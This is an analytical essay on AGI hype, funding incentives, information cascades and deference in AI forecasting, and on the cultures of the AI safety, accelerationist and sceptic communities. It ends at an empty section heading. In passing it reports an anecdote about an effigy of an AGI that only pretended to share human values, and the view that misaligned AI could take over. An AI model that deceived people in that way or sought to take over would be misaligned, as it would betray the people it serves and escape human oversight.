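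The promise soon became larger and more specific. In 2018 OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which made the term "AGI" respectable among companies, investors and journalists, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025). In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure suited it. It created a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) pointed out that OpenAI had been founded to oppose the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would probably need more capital than any non-profit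 had ever raised (Fortune, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, 2019).

Microsoft announced a further $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest single funding round ever for a private technology start-up. Investors in the two latest rounds could reportedly reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI did not remove its non-profit controls by certain dates. In May 2025 the company said the non-profit would stay in charge, but Altman also proposed replacing the capped-profit structure. Altman's forecasts had also become bolder. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and by January 2025 he was saying that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

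Van Lente's account fits this history well and helps explain which promises OpenAI relaxed. It relaxed its promises of openness and freedom from financial pressure, which had no investors behind them, but stood by its promise of AGI, which had billions of dollars behind it. In 2023 it withheld the technical details of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI's researchers found that bigger models worked better, so the company sought the money to build them. Both explanations fit the record so far. They would differ if AGI began to look unattainable, because a company that was only following the evidence would say so, while a company with obligations would find that very hard. That hasn't happened, so OpenAI's history illustrates the theory without testing it much.

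Large investments are also weaker evidence of belief than they seem. Suppose an investor will either receive 100 times the stake or lose everything. If we ignore the years of waiting, the bet breaks even at a 1 in 100 chance of success. Someone who thinks the promise is 95% likely to fail could still rationally invest, and would have good reason to hope that other people take the promise more seriously.

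### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A promise can come true because people invest in it. The standard example is Moore's law. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, later a founder of the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, and predicted that this would continue. Disco and van der Meulen (2009) argue that chip-making techniques cannot explain why the prediction held so well. Laboratories planned around it and worked harder when they risked falling behind. Firms used it to decide whether to develop products that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments subsidised their own firms to help them keep up. Firms came to treat the prediction as a schedule, and each had reason to fear that its rivals would meet it.

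MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* calls Moore's law "as much a sustaining ideology as an engineering insight", but also a magnificent exception, since innovators are generally bad at managing expectations. The law's record is also somewhat less impressive than its reputation, because Moore first expected a doubling every year and changed this to every two years in 1975, so people partly fitted the law to the chips. We also can't know how fast chips would have improved through ordinary competition without the law.

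A forecast helps to bring about what it predicts only if people act on it and their actions can make a difference. Forecasts of better computer chips could do this because there was a great deal of room to make components smaller. A forecast that merely sells what it predicts also gets people to act, but their money and effort don't make it any more likely to come true, just as no schedule could have made a perpetual motion machine work.

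More spending has improved AI in at least one respect. In 2020 OpenAI researchers reported that language models improved predictably as they grew, which gave investors a rough idea of what a larger budget would buy. ChatGPT's success then strengthened the case for spending more. To this extent the forecast of better AI has helped to make itself true, much as Moore's law did. But the 2020 curves measured how well a model predicts text, not how close it was to AGI, so investors had to make a separate assumption that better prediction would lead there.

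The two kinds of forecast can be hard to tell apart at the time. In 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving "almost" a solved problem, and in 2017 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the vision could be realised "right now". Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, calls driverless cars perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology of all. As forecasts, both statements were wrong by years. Yet driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the years of investment did pay for something real. (Waymo, the first company to offer such rides widely, made neither claim.)

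### Promises too distant to check

Most hype is short-lived because, within a few years of being announced, a product either works or disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI is different and calls it "deep hype", meaning long-running overpromising about the transformation of civilisation. These promises extend so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now, and investors therefore never reach the point where they would normally lose patience.

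In this account, nine kinds of uncertainty keep deep hype going. Four concern AGI itself: what the term means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive, and how it will earn money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each uncertainty lets promoters adjust their promises. If AGI disappoints as a tutor, they can say it may still cure cancer, whereas the backers of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin struggle to recover if it fails at its job. The uncertainty about money is especially odd, because OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once it had produced at least $100 billion in profits, a threshold that an accountant could check but that reveals little about intelligence.

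Venture capitalists, who fund young companies in the hope of very rapid growth, give founders a motive to make big promises. They back companies that have no profits and sometimes no product, and Belsunces Gonçalves says they explicitly encourage founders to overpromise. They also present risky investments as a moral duty to protect humanity's future.

*Deep Hype* is a theoretical paper built on selected statements by prominent people. It doesn't count how often AI leaders make vague promises rather than precise ones, or measure whether vagueness attracts more money. It wrongly places the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after a Senate hearing on AI. The letter came nearly two months before the hearing. The paper also groups Eliezer Yudkowsky with "cyberlibertarians", who believe in free markets and resist regulation, even though it cites his article demanding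 that governments shut AI development down.

The paper's own quotations also count against the idea of an undefined future, because some of them give specific dates that are close. In 2011 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 Demis Hassabis said it would begin to happen in 2030. The criticism fits Dario Amodei's 2024 forecast better. He said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer, so no arrival date could prove him wrong. His forecast may still have been an honest description of what he knew.

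### Researchers and the race for novelty

An earlier account by Thais puts more of the responsibility on researchers. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, and many leading academics receive money from technology companies. Funders expect quick results, so researchers gain by exaggerating the novelty and speed of their work and saying less about its reliability. In one case, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a standard image recognition test and used the inflated score in its marketing.

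Exaggeration can also begin with an honest mistake. A system may do well on a test because the test data resemble its training data, and then fail elsewhere. An outside audit of a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed most cases and raised many false alarms. The tool already existed, so hospitals could have checked the claims about it before buying it. Hype about existing products like this one does ordinary damage that has nothing to do with AGI.

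Thais defines hype very broadly, however, as any claim about what AI can do that lacks rigorous evidence or theory. Almost every forecast counts as hype under this definition, including the forecast that current methods will never produce AGI. Thais also objects to researchers who called AlphaZero, a game-playing system, "superhuman" and said that it worked "without human knowledge". "Superhuman" was a fair description of how well it played, but "without human knowledge" is misleading, since people designed the system and understood the game.

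### Promises that people have since checked

Belsunces Gonçalves writes that belief in AGI steers investment and policy, "often without delivering tangible progress". The claim about progress was already doubtful when the paper appeared. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. AI systems have since helped settle famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check such proofs regardless of the companies' commercial interests. The paper also treats it as settled that AGI is not technically feasible, a position that was too strong in 2025 and is harder to defend now.

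These successes verify only some of the promises. Hassabis has also spoken of curing terrible diseases, finding new sources of energy and colonising the galaxy, and Altman has written that many goods will eventually become dramatically cheaper. A proof in number theory is decent evidence that AI will be able to do more scientific research, but poor evidence about who will share the gains. Belsunces Gonçalves is right that the visible progress of existing systems lends credibility to much larger claims. This happens more easily when progress is faster. The theory of deep hype therefore no longer applies to the claims about ability, but it still applies to many of the claims about abundance and human destiny.

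### Incentives to warn and to dismiss

Fear of AI and doubts about it can also be profitable. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, and the critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con*. A book arguing that the future of AI is uncertain would probably sell fewer copies. The same is probably true of newsletters and podcasts, whose audiences often subscribe to hear a particular view.

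Grants have a similar effect. Thais notes that work on preventing an AI catastrophe has attracted massive funding, while groups addressing present harms receive relatively little. It would be awkward for a charity founded to prevent extinction to tell its donors that the danger had turned out to be small, or for a centre that studies algorithmic bias to say that the money should go elsewhere. Doubt about language models can also attract investors, as with the company Yann LeCun founded to build an alternative.

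None of this shows that anyone is insincere. Book royalties and charitable grants are tiny beside a $40 billion funding round, but they can still matter a great deal to someone whose salary depends on them.

### Is talk of doom a form of marketing?

Warnings of extinction are hard to explain if AI forecasts are only salesmanship. Companies don't normally advertise that their products could kill customers. Tobacco firms, for example, spent decades casting doubt on the dangers of smoking.

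Critics reply that warning about AI's dangers also promotes it. A system that could end the world must be extremely capable, so an investor or a general may take the warning as a recommendation. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that warnings let technology leaders pose as guardians of the future. Altman has also sold a remedy through Worldcoin, another of his ventures, which offers proof of identity and financial services for a world full of AI. Warnings may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

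Amodei, the chief executive of an AI company, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he had mostly avoided discussing AI's benefits, partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He then predicted the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett, who compares the essay with one that Altman published within weeks of it, thinks that admitting the problem makes the grand promises more persuasive. The comparison covers only two essays, and Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't show how readers responded.

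There is a good deal to say against the marketing argument. The warnings are older than the companies. I. J. Good raised the question of control in 1965, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a year before OpenAI existed. Fear did help to bring in OpenAI's first money, but it came as donations to a non-profit with nothing to sell. Some of the people who warn have also given up money or position to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. And Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known investors in AI, has written that slowing AI down will cost lives and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder". If talk of doom reliably raised money, he would have little reason to attack it. (A critic could reply that Andreessen backs many small companies, which would suffer most from new rules.)

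The argument also risks being impossible to disprove. If silence about danger counts as hiding it and warnings count as advertising, nothing a company says could count against the theory. A better test is how companies act when a warning would hurt their interests. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models. OpenAI, whose chief executive had warned the Senate about AI's dangers a year earlier, opposed the bill and said it preferred federal rules. Anthropic wrote that after amendments the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. OpenAI's conduct fits the critics' case better than Anthropic's does, so the accusation is too broad when applied to the whole industry.

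A warning that serves a company's interests may still be true. Most people who repeat or mock these warnings own no shares in an AI company and receive no grants. Money can explain why someone published a claim and paid to spread it, but it explains much less about why people with nothing to gain became so sure of it. Many of them got their confidence from one another.

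## Models of how confidence spreads through a group

A group can become very confident on very little evidence, even if every member is honest and reasons well. Economists showed this in 1992 with simple models in which people choose one after another, each seeing what earlier people chose. Later theories add distrust of opponents and the fear of losing friends. The theories differ on what happens when new evidence arrives, so it matters which of them fits the debates about AI.

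### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard model, which is easy to adapt to AI forecasts.

Suppose AGI will arrive either soon or late, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Each person has a private hint, perhaps from using AI at work, that is right 70% of the time. They take turns announcing "soon" or "late", and everyone hears the announcements but not the hints. The first person announces their hint. If the second person's hint agrees, they say the same thing. If it doesn't, the two hints cancel out, and we assume that a person facing a tie follows their own hint. So the first two announcements reveal both people's hints.

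Suppose the third person has heard "soon" twice but has a hint for "late". Each hint multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The two hints for "soon" make it 5.44 times as likely as "late", and the contrary hint brings this back down to 2.33, which is a 70% chance of "soon", so the third person should say "soon". But they would have said "soon" whichever hint they had. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from their answer and faces the same choice, as does everyone afterwards, so a thousand people can end up agreeing on the basis of two hints.

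The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their hints cancel, and the next two people start over. So about 15% of cascades settle on the wrong answer, or 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49). Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a person facing a tie tosses a coin, which makes the second announcement less informative and raises the share to about 25%. If a hundred people pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries.

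*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes a hundred people choosing between restaurants A and B, where common opinion very slightly favours A. Ninety-nine of them have private hints that B is better, but the one whose hint favours A happens to choose first. All hundred go to A. The second person acts sensibly by following the first, but doing so hides a hint that would have helped everyone else. Banerjee calls this harm to others a "herd externality", and shows that people might all agree in advance to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

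The model suits AI investors better than AI forecasters. An investor can see that a rival has bought shares in an AI company but not what doubts the rival had. Forecasters usually give reasons, and often give probabilities, which carry more information than a yes or no. In the worked case, a third person who announced a probability would say 93% if their hint favoured "soon" and 70% if it favoured "late". Listeners could then tell which hint the speaker had, so no cascade would form. But this requires listeners to know whose opinions the speaker had already taken into account, which people seldom know in real conversations.

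Cascades are also fragile. A cascade rests on about two hints however many people have joined it, so a single piece of public evidence no stronger than one more hint can be enough to make people with contrary hints speak up. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this with conformity that people enforce by punishing dissent, which tends to become harder to break the longer it lasts. A cascade alone is therefore a poor explanation of a doctrine, because its members would change their minds as soon as decent evidence arrived, but it could explain how a group came to hold a belief that something else then protected.

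*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) reviews the many experiments that have tested these models. In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory by having students guess, in turn, which of two urns a ball came from. People in such experiments often trust their own evidence more than they should under the model. This makes their own guesses somewhat less accurate but helps everyone who guesses after them.

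### Counting one source ten times

Double counting is a simpler error, and probably a more common one in arguments about AI. Suppose someone starts with even odds that AGI will arrive soon, then hears ten acquaintances say it will, and doubles the odds each time. The odds become 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. But multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the endorsements are independent. If all ten acquaintances are deferring to the same forecaster, their endorsements count as one, and the odds should be 2 to 1, or 67%. If they got their views from three independent forecasters, the odds should be 8 to 1, or 89%. A sceptic who reads ten columns that all quote the same professor can make the same mistake.

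Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, worried that people in the effective altruist community were treating one another's timelines as independent when all of them came from perhaps ten people. Few people who stated a timeline seemed to have worked it out for themselves, and few said where they had got it. The community might then come to think it had more or less settled the question. Clarke proposed that people name their source, for example by saying that they simply defer to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had written a long report on the subject, because she seemed to have thought about it most.

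One reader replied with a story from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI would soon reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The reader talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from smart people, and traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis. The dozen endorsements were worth only one. The prediction proved correct about a year later, so a copied claim can be true, but the number of people repeating it is very weak evidence for it.

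Giving reasons is less of a safeguard than it seems. Another reader pointed out that when someone cites technical facts to support an AI timeline, listeners may think the facts persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out counterarguments or never heard them.

Ninety-one forum users answered the survey that accompanied Clarke's post. They most often said they relied on their own judgement or on Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Some of these people worked together or used similar arguments, so there were fewer independent sources than names. These results partly support Clarke's suspicion, but many respondents said they relied on their own judgement, which counts against it. They may have overstated their independence, since the community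 admires independent thinking, and the people who chose to answer were probably not typical.

### Why camps move apart

Cascades and double counting explain why people come to agree. They don't explain why camps that see the same news become more opposed.

Group polarisation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has written about extensively, is the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after talking to one another. If most members of a group lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will too. People also want to be in good standing with the group, and they grow more confident when others agree with them. In 2005 Sunstein and two colleagues had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change and other political questions in separate groups. Discussion made the groups more extreme and their members' views more alike. If people mostly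 talk about AI with others who share their leaning, the theory predicts that discussion will make worried groups more worried and sceptical groups more sceptical, even if nobody brings new facts.

According to the theory of identity-protective reasoning, associated with the psychologist Dan Kahan, people have a reason, often an unconscious one, to judge evidence by whether it suits their group. One person's opinion about AI has no noticeable effect on how AI turns out, but the wrong opinion may lose that person friends or a job. Kahan and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results that was easy to misread. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers read it correctly more often. When the same figures were about gun control, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Later attempts to repeat the finding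 about numerical skill have had mixed results. If it holds, clever people are as prone to this bias as anyone else, including in communities that prize cleverness. The theory applies only where an opinion has become a sign of group membership, so it gives no reason to expect bias on a technical question that neither side cares about.

Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall have shown that camps can form without any such loyalties. In their model, scientists choose between a familiar treatment, which works half the time, and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know it is. Each scientist uses whichever treatment they think is better and shares the results. Their paper *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) reports that the scientists always end up agreeing if they all trust one another's evidence equally.

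In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall changed one assumption, so that scientists trust evidence less when it comes from someone whose beliefs are further from their own. Let *d* be the gap between two people's probabilities and *m* the strength of their distrust. A listener moves a fraction 1 − *m* × *d* of the distance that fully trusted evidence would move them, or not at all if this fraction is zero or less. If *m* is 2, someone at 40% who hears a result from someone at 70% moves 40% of the full distance, while someone at 10% doesn't move. The group can split permanently, because people who doubt the new treatment stop using it, get no results of their own, and ignore the results of the people who could correct them.

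This can happen to people who all want the truth. Sceptics about AI might discount test scores because enthusiasts report them, and people who expect rapid change might discount evidence of slow adoption because economists report it. Distrust can even make people more confident of the opposite of what they are told. A reader of Clarke's post called this "anti-deference": when Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI methods, says that these methods can't lead to AGI, people who don't take him seriously may become *more* confident that AGI is near. O'Connor and Weatherall have also modelled distrust this strong.

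In the later model, scientists consider several questions at once and distrust people who disagree with them overall. Their opinions on unrelated questions then become correlated. This could help explain why people's AI timelines often help predict their views on regulation. However, the models don't include people who lie or have something to sell. Some distrust of what a company says about its own product is sensible, and we can't learn from a simulation how much is too much. As far as is publicly known, no one has measured *m* among people arguing about AI.

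### Warnings from inside the community

The rationalist community has long worried about these problems. In December 2007 Yudkowsky published three essays on how groups go wrong. *Affective Death Spirals* begins with the halo effect, in which one good quality makes us think better of a person's others. Yudkowsky argued that a great idea can have a halo too. People who love the idea use it to explain more and more, and each explanation feels like a confirmation, which makes them love it more. Mild enthusiasm dies down, but beyond some point it keeps growing, like a nuclear chain reaction.

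*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) adds a way for a group to become more confident without anyone changing their mind. When a group suffers a setback, its most doubtful members are the most likely to leave. Suppose five members are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% sure of something, an average of 70%. If the two most doubtful leave, the average rises to 80%, and those who remain hear fewer objections. Yudkowsky therefore advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. One of his examples came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 study. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, has since shown that the study's central claims are false, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

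In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it constantly resists, much as a house warms up when the air conditioning is off. Neither having a good cause nor calling it "rationality" protects a group from this. He thought people should ask "How much cultishness and where?", which is a better question than the one most critics of these communities ask, whether a group is a cult.

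Yudkowsky's essays are perceptive, but they rely on analogies with physics and a few anecdotes, not measurements. His warnings also don't show that people heeded them. One reader asked whether a community that studies bias becomes more honest or just better at rationalising, and Kahan's experiment raises roughly the same question.

Fifteen years later, members of the same communities were arguing about how far to defer to Yudkowsky. In *Death with Dignity*, a 2022 post, he presented humanity's destruction by AI as nearly certain. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) wrote that Yudkowsky's post had caused a great stir despite containing no substantial new arguments. He took this as a sign that many people were influenced by the mere fact that Yudkowsky believed it. Garfinkel argued that people should look at Yudkowsky's record, which in his view showed a bias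 towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He described his examples as cherry-picked, and later conceded that he should have explained how he chose them and that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserved.

A critic replied that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that people who never make bold claims look reliable only because they have no record. On this view, deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and a good source of ideas needn't be a good source of probabilities. Garfinkel agreed that these were separate questions, but thought the community had already decided to take AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%. He also pointed out that overconfidence can lead someone to adopt an idea early. I find it hard to see how the critic's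 defence could support adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty, rather than reading his arguments.

### When relying on others makes sense

Garfinkel also called it "natural and rational" for newcomers to defer to people who know more, and the cascade model supports this. In the worked example, someone who joins a cascade is right about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who follows only their own hint. But people who come later have less evidence, because a copier's choice doesn't reveal the copier's own hint.

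People can avoid much of this loss by giving two numbers, one for their own impression and one that accounts for other people's views. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) usually states probabilities close to the first number, to avoid "deference cascades". Accounting for others' views would move the commenter's median date somewhat later, so deference doesn't always pull people towards earlier dates. The commenter admits the two numbers are hard to separate, because even the first came partly from talking to many people.

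It also matters whom people defer to. *Disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when effective altruists err, they tend to respect expert consensus too little. But AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders give different dates, so someone who decides to trust the experts still has to choose which ones.

Agreement may also come from shared evidence. If ten doctors look at the same X-ray and all see a broken leg, the leg is almost certainly broken, even though their agreement isn't ten independent proofs. Similarly, ten forecasters who have all studied the same measurements of AI progress may be right to agree. We should count the measurements as one body of evidence, then judge how strong it is.

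### Telling a cascade from a justified consensus

Several observations would help to separate copying from shared evidence.

| Observation | If people are mostly copying | If they share good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people where their forecasts came from | Most trails end at a few names | Most trails end at evidence that people can explain |
| Collect forecasts before people see the group's | The forecasts are scattered | The forecasts are already close together |
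| Show the group's forecast to a random half | That half moves a long way towards it | That half moves only a little |
| Compare groups that have little contact | They often settle on different answers | They move in the same direction |
| Publish a modest piece of contrary evidence | Opinion may shift suddenly | Opinion shifts modestly |

For AI, people have made only some of these observations, and none of them very well. Clarke's survey is a rough attempt at the first. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five types of expert and finds that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years. This is some evidence against pure copying within one community, though the groups can read one another's forecasts and none of them seems especially reliable. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* interprets the same trend as members of a subculture "just saying increasingly small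 numbers to each other". The trend alone can't show whether people were copying one another or honestly revising their views, because AI was improving quickly at the same time and either would have shortened the estimates.

A randomised test would be the most informative, but nobody appears to have published one on AI timelines. The organisers of a forecasting panel could run one inexpensively by asking every member for a private forecast and reasons, showing a randomly chosen half the panel's median, and then asking everyone again. If the members who saw the median moved towards it but could give no new reason, that would be good evidence of copying.

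## What observers have found inside the communities

Only observation, not modelling, can show whether people who argue about AI really copy one another or punish dissent. Sociologists, reporters and critics have observed them, but most have focused on people concerned about AI risk. If a habit has been recorded in only one camp, that may be because nobody has looked for it in the others.

### A study of the AI safety field

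Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues give the fullest academic account in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They examined the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their account covers roughly the two years around the release of ChatGPT, and the field has changed since.

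The researchers illustrate recruitment with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. By then, one community has informed most of the student's big decisions. Shazeda Ahmed, the lead researcher, adds two more influences in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*: a short canon of other books and the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists jobs at AI companies as ways to prevent catastrophe.

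A recruit on a path like this can easily count one argument as three after hearing it from a student group, a reading list and a careers adviser. Some insiders also worry about how well the arguments are checked. According to *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, organisers want to get people working on the problem, so they have less incentive to check that their arguments are solid, and many of them are not experts in AI safety or machine learning. Medicine and economics also recruit students, give them a canon and find them jobs, so having such a path matters less than whether recruits go on hearing good objections.

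The team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money for the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried until his exchange went bankrupt. Many of its grants went to organisations and media projects that spread effective altruist and longtermist ideas. This was a sensible way to start studying a field that has no membership list, but people who share a funder are bound to look connected. Ahmed also told Overthink that people who want to halt AI development altogether are "not particularly well funded", which counts against the idea that donors reward the most extreme position.

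Much of the field's research appears on forums without peer review, and because the problem feels urgent, people build on one another's posts very quickly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, cites warnings by Ahmed and colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that it could become a "monoculture" in which everyone starts from the same assumptions.

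Its prize competitions, however, sometimes reward dissent. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, ran a contest for arguments that could change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023), who announced the results for the funder, reported 135 submissions and first prizes of $50,000. A group that punished all dissent would be unlikely to fund such a contest. But the funder set the questions, and a stronger test of its openness would be whether its grants changed afterwards.

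Ahmed criticises the field as well as observing it. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, Ahmed previously worked at the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on the harm AI does at present. In the podcast, Ahmed calls the release of ChatGPT a "marketing stunt" and says institutions fell for hype. The study appeared in a journal issue on ideology and power in AI, whose editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue in *Introduction for the special issue* that a small group of wealthy industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in print. But some of what Ahmed reports doesn't fit a hostile account. Most interviewees were "very earnest", and some did not identify as effective altruists at all. Many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma.

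The AI safety community is probably less uniform than the word "community" suggests. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, considers it too loose to define precisely, since it includes people from many countries and professions, some of whom would lose money if governments restricted AI. In McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but more of them disputed the standard views than the interviewers had expected. The sample is too small to show how common dissent is, though it does show that some experts will voice it when asked.

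There is better evidence that the field keeps apart from its critics. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly stay within their own networks, and the links between the two are fragile. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. The field is much less separate from industry. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in 2026, mapped collaborations and found people with mixed credentials who connect universities to AI companies.

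### Belief inside the AI companies

Reporters who spend time around AI companies find that many of the staff mean what they say about the technology. For *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 260 people, more than 90 of whom were current or former OpenAI employees. She describes a retreat for the company's senior scientists at which Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, burned a wooden effigy representing an AGI that had seemed to share human values but turned out to be lying. Hao is a severe critic who compares AI companies to colonial empires, and any writer would have wanted to include such a dramatic scene. Even so, the scene is hard to reconcile with the theory that talk of danger is only a show for investors, because the audience was the company's own scientists.

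Another journalist, Jasmine Sun, goes to the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI subcultures and interviews people off the record. In a conversation that Qureshi introduces on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sun recalls someone whose greater worry was that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show. This person thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people do. Sun doesn't think the view is common in AI companies. If a company had 3,000 employees and 1% held this view, a reporter could still find 30 believers to write about. Reporting of this kind can establish that a belief exists, and often why people hold it, but finding out how common it is would take a survey of people who weren't selected for being interesting.

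Personal accounts are even more selective. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argues that the loudest warnings about AI come from a single internet subculture, the rationalists, and that the public should know its history before trusting it. The essay is openly hostile. Duncan promises to describe coercive psychological workshops, a plan to breed cleverer children, and a splinter group whose members have links to six deaths. These are serious matters, but a splinter group is poor evidence about the community it left, and none of this bears on whether AI is dangerous.

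More usefully, Duncan describes the Secular Solstice, a ceremony held in a Berkeley music hall in December 2025. Nearly five hundred people attended, some of whom worked on building or containing AI. The ceremony included readings and a choir of 28, and the chandeliers went dark one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, told the room, "Guys… I don't think we're gonna make it." Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, started the event in 2011 with nineteen friends and has described his role as that of a "village priest". He put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

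People who sing together about the end of humanity clearly share more than a forecast, and they would lose friends if they left the group. It is therefore plausible that their belief resembles a doctrine in being tied to belonging, but whether they ignore evidence remains an open question. At least one of the ceremony's leaders, Arnold, was examining it critically and had begun to worry that it was no longer a healthy way to think about extinction.

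### Accelerationists and their creed

Effective accelerationism, whose name is a play on effective altruism, combines jokes with a grand theory of life's purpose. Its founders borrow from the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter tends to organise itself in ways that use up energy, which might explain how life began. They conclude that life serves the universe's purpose by spreading and using ever more energy. Verdon, the movement's best-known founder, measures progress on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. Although energy use can be measured, no measurement could show that using more serves a purpose of the universe, so this part of the theory, like a doctrine, can't be tested against evidence.

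Supporters of e/acc can easily show their allegiance by adding the label to their social media profiles, as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan did in 2023. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. "Decel" covers both a person who wants to ban superintelligence and a person who wants one more safety test before a release, so it marks someone as an opponent without specifying their views.

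Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) has the form of a creed. It repeats "we believe", and it opens by telling readers that they have been lied to, then announces "the good news", the literal meaning of "gospel". A section called "The Enemy" lists ideas to oppose, among them existential risk, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. The manifesto ends with a list of patron saints, whom readers are to study "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", so anyone who doubts a claim has to find the evidence alone.

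The text also says that its enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and it praises free inquiry and distrust of experts. A reader could take the creed as a literary device. It is also hard to know how literally to take the rest of the movement's writing, much of which is half joking and comes from pseudonymous accounts. (Verdon wrote under a pseudonym until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 with the help of voice analysis.) No study of accelerationists comparable to Ahmed and colleagues' seems to exist, so it is hard to say whether a member who admitted that AI might be dangerous would lose standing.

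### Sceptics and the cost of admitting progress

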